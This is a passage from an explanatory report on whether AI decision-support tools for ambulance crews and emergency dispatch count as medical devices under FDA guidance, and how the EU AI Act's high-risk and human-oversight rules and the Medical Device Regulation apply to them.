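EMSGlass could fail the first criterion because its camera looks for pills and alcohol. The FDA counts a picture as a medical image if software analyses it for a medical purpose, even if nobody took it for that purpose. Under the third criterion, a prioritised list of options can qualify, while the single protocol name that CognitiveEMS displays looks more like a directive. EMTs and paramedics probably count as health professionals, since the definition includes people whom a state has certified to give care. Software that advises patients or caregivers remains a device. This would probably include a CPR coach for bystanders.

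In 2026 the FDA relaxed its policy on software that gives a single recommendation. It does not intend to enforce device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the agency doesn't define "clinically appropriate" and that the leniency has limits. The policy would seldom help a protocol recommender, because several protocols are often plausible early in a call and because software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion anyway.

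That criterion is decisive because the FDA considers that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision cannot meet it, since the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the recommendation. Some of the FDA's examples are close to ambulance work. Software that recommends a care pathway for long-standing back pain can benefit from the leniency, but the same software remains a device when the pain follows an injury. In the FDA's public briefing *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), officials gave further examples of devices, including an alert for stroke or sepsis and a tool that indicates whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major centre. A recommender for emergency calls would therefore very likely be a device, even if it listed three protocols with reasons.

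*5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, explains that the agency moved the time limit from the third criterion to the fourth without changing its overall approach, and still hasn't defined "time-critical". Officials said at the briefing that an acute setting alone does not determine whether a decision is time-critical. A tool for routine calls, or for reviewing cases afterwards, might therefore escape regulation, as would an app that only displays the protocol a responder selects. The test depends on the intended use, so a medical director should compare the vendor's stated use with what crews will do, because a product labelled for non-urgent decisions is a poor choice for emergencies such as respiratory arrest.

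The FDA bases its caution on the claim that urgency increases automation bias, citing a 2004 conference paper. The timed trauma experiment suggests that the effect may depend on whether people decide what to do before they see a suggestion. Crews often haven't, so the agency's caution seems justified.

Device status means that the FDA can require the maker to meet device rules, which may include clearance or approval before sale. The guidance is also a useful specification for oversight, whatever a product's legal status. It recommends telling users what the software is for, what information it needs, how its developers built and tested it, and what is missing or unusual in the patient's data. A responder can learn the first three in training, but the software has to show missing or unusual data during the call, such as the missing glucose reading for the man at his desk.

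### European Union: high-risk uses and human oversight

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies AI as high-risk when it is used to evaluate emergency calls, set dispatch priorities or triage emergency patients. Software like the Welsh cardiac arrest tool would fall under the first of these uses. A recommender that helps a crew choose treatment is less clearly triage, but it could also be high-risk as a medical device. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 generally puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa, or in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. Devices in these classes must be assessed by an independent body, and the AI Act as adopted treats AI in them as high-risk.

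Article 14 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For an ambulance service, a reject button would not be enough if crews weren't trained in when to use it or feared punishment for using it.

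The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses named in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Medical Device Regulation applies in the meantime, so the delay does not allow vendors to sell an unassessed recommender.
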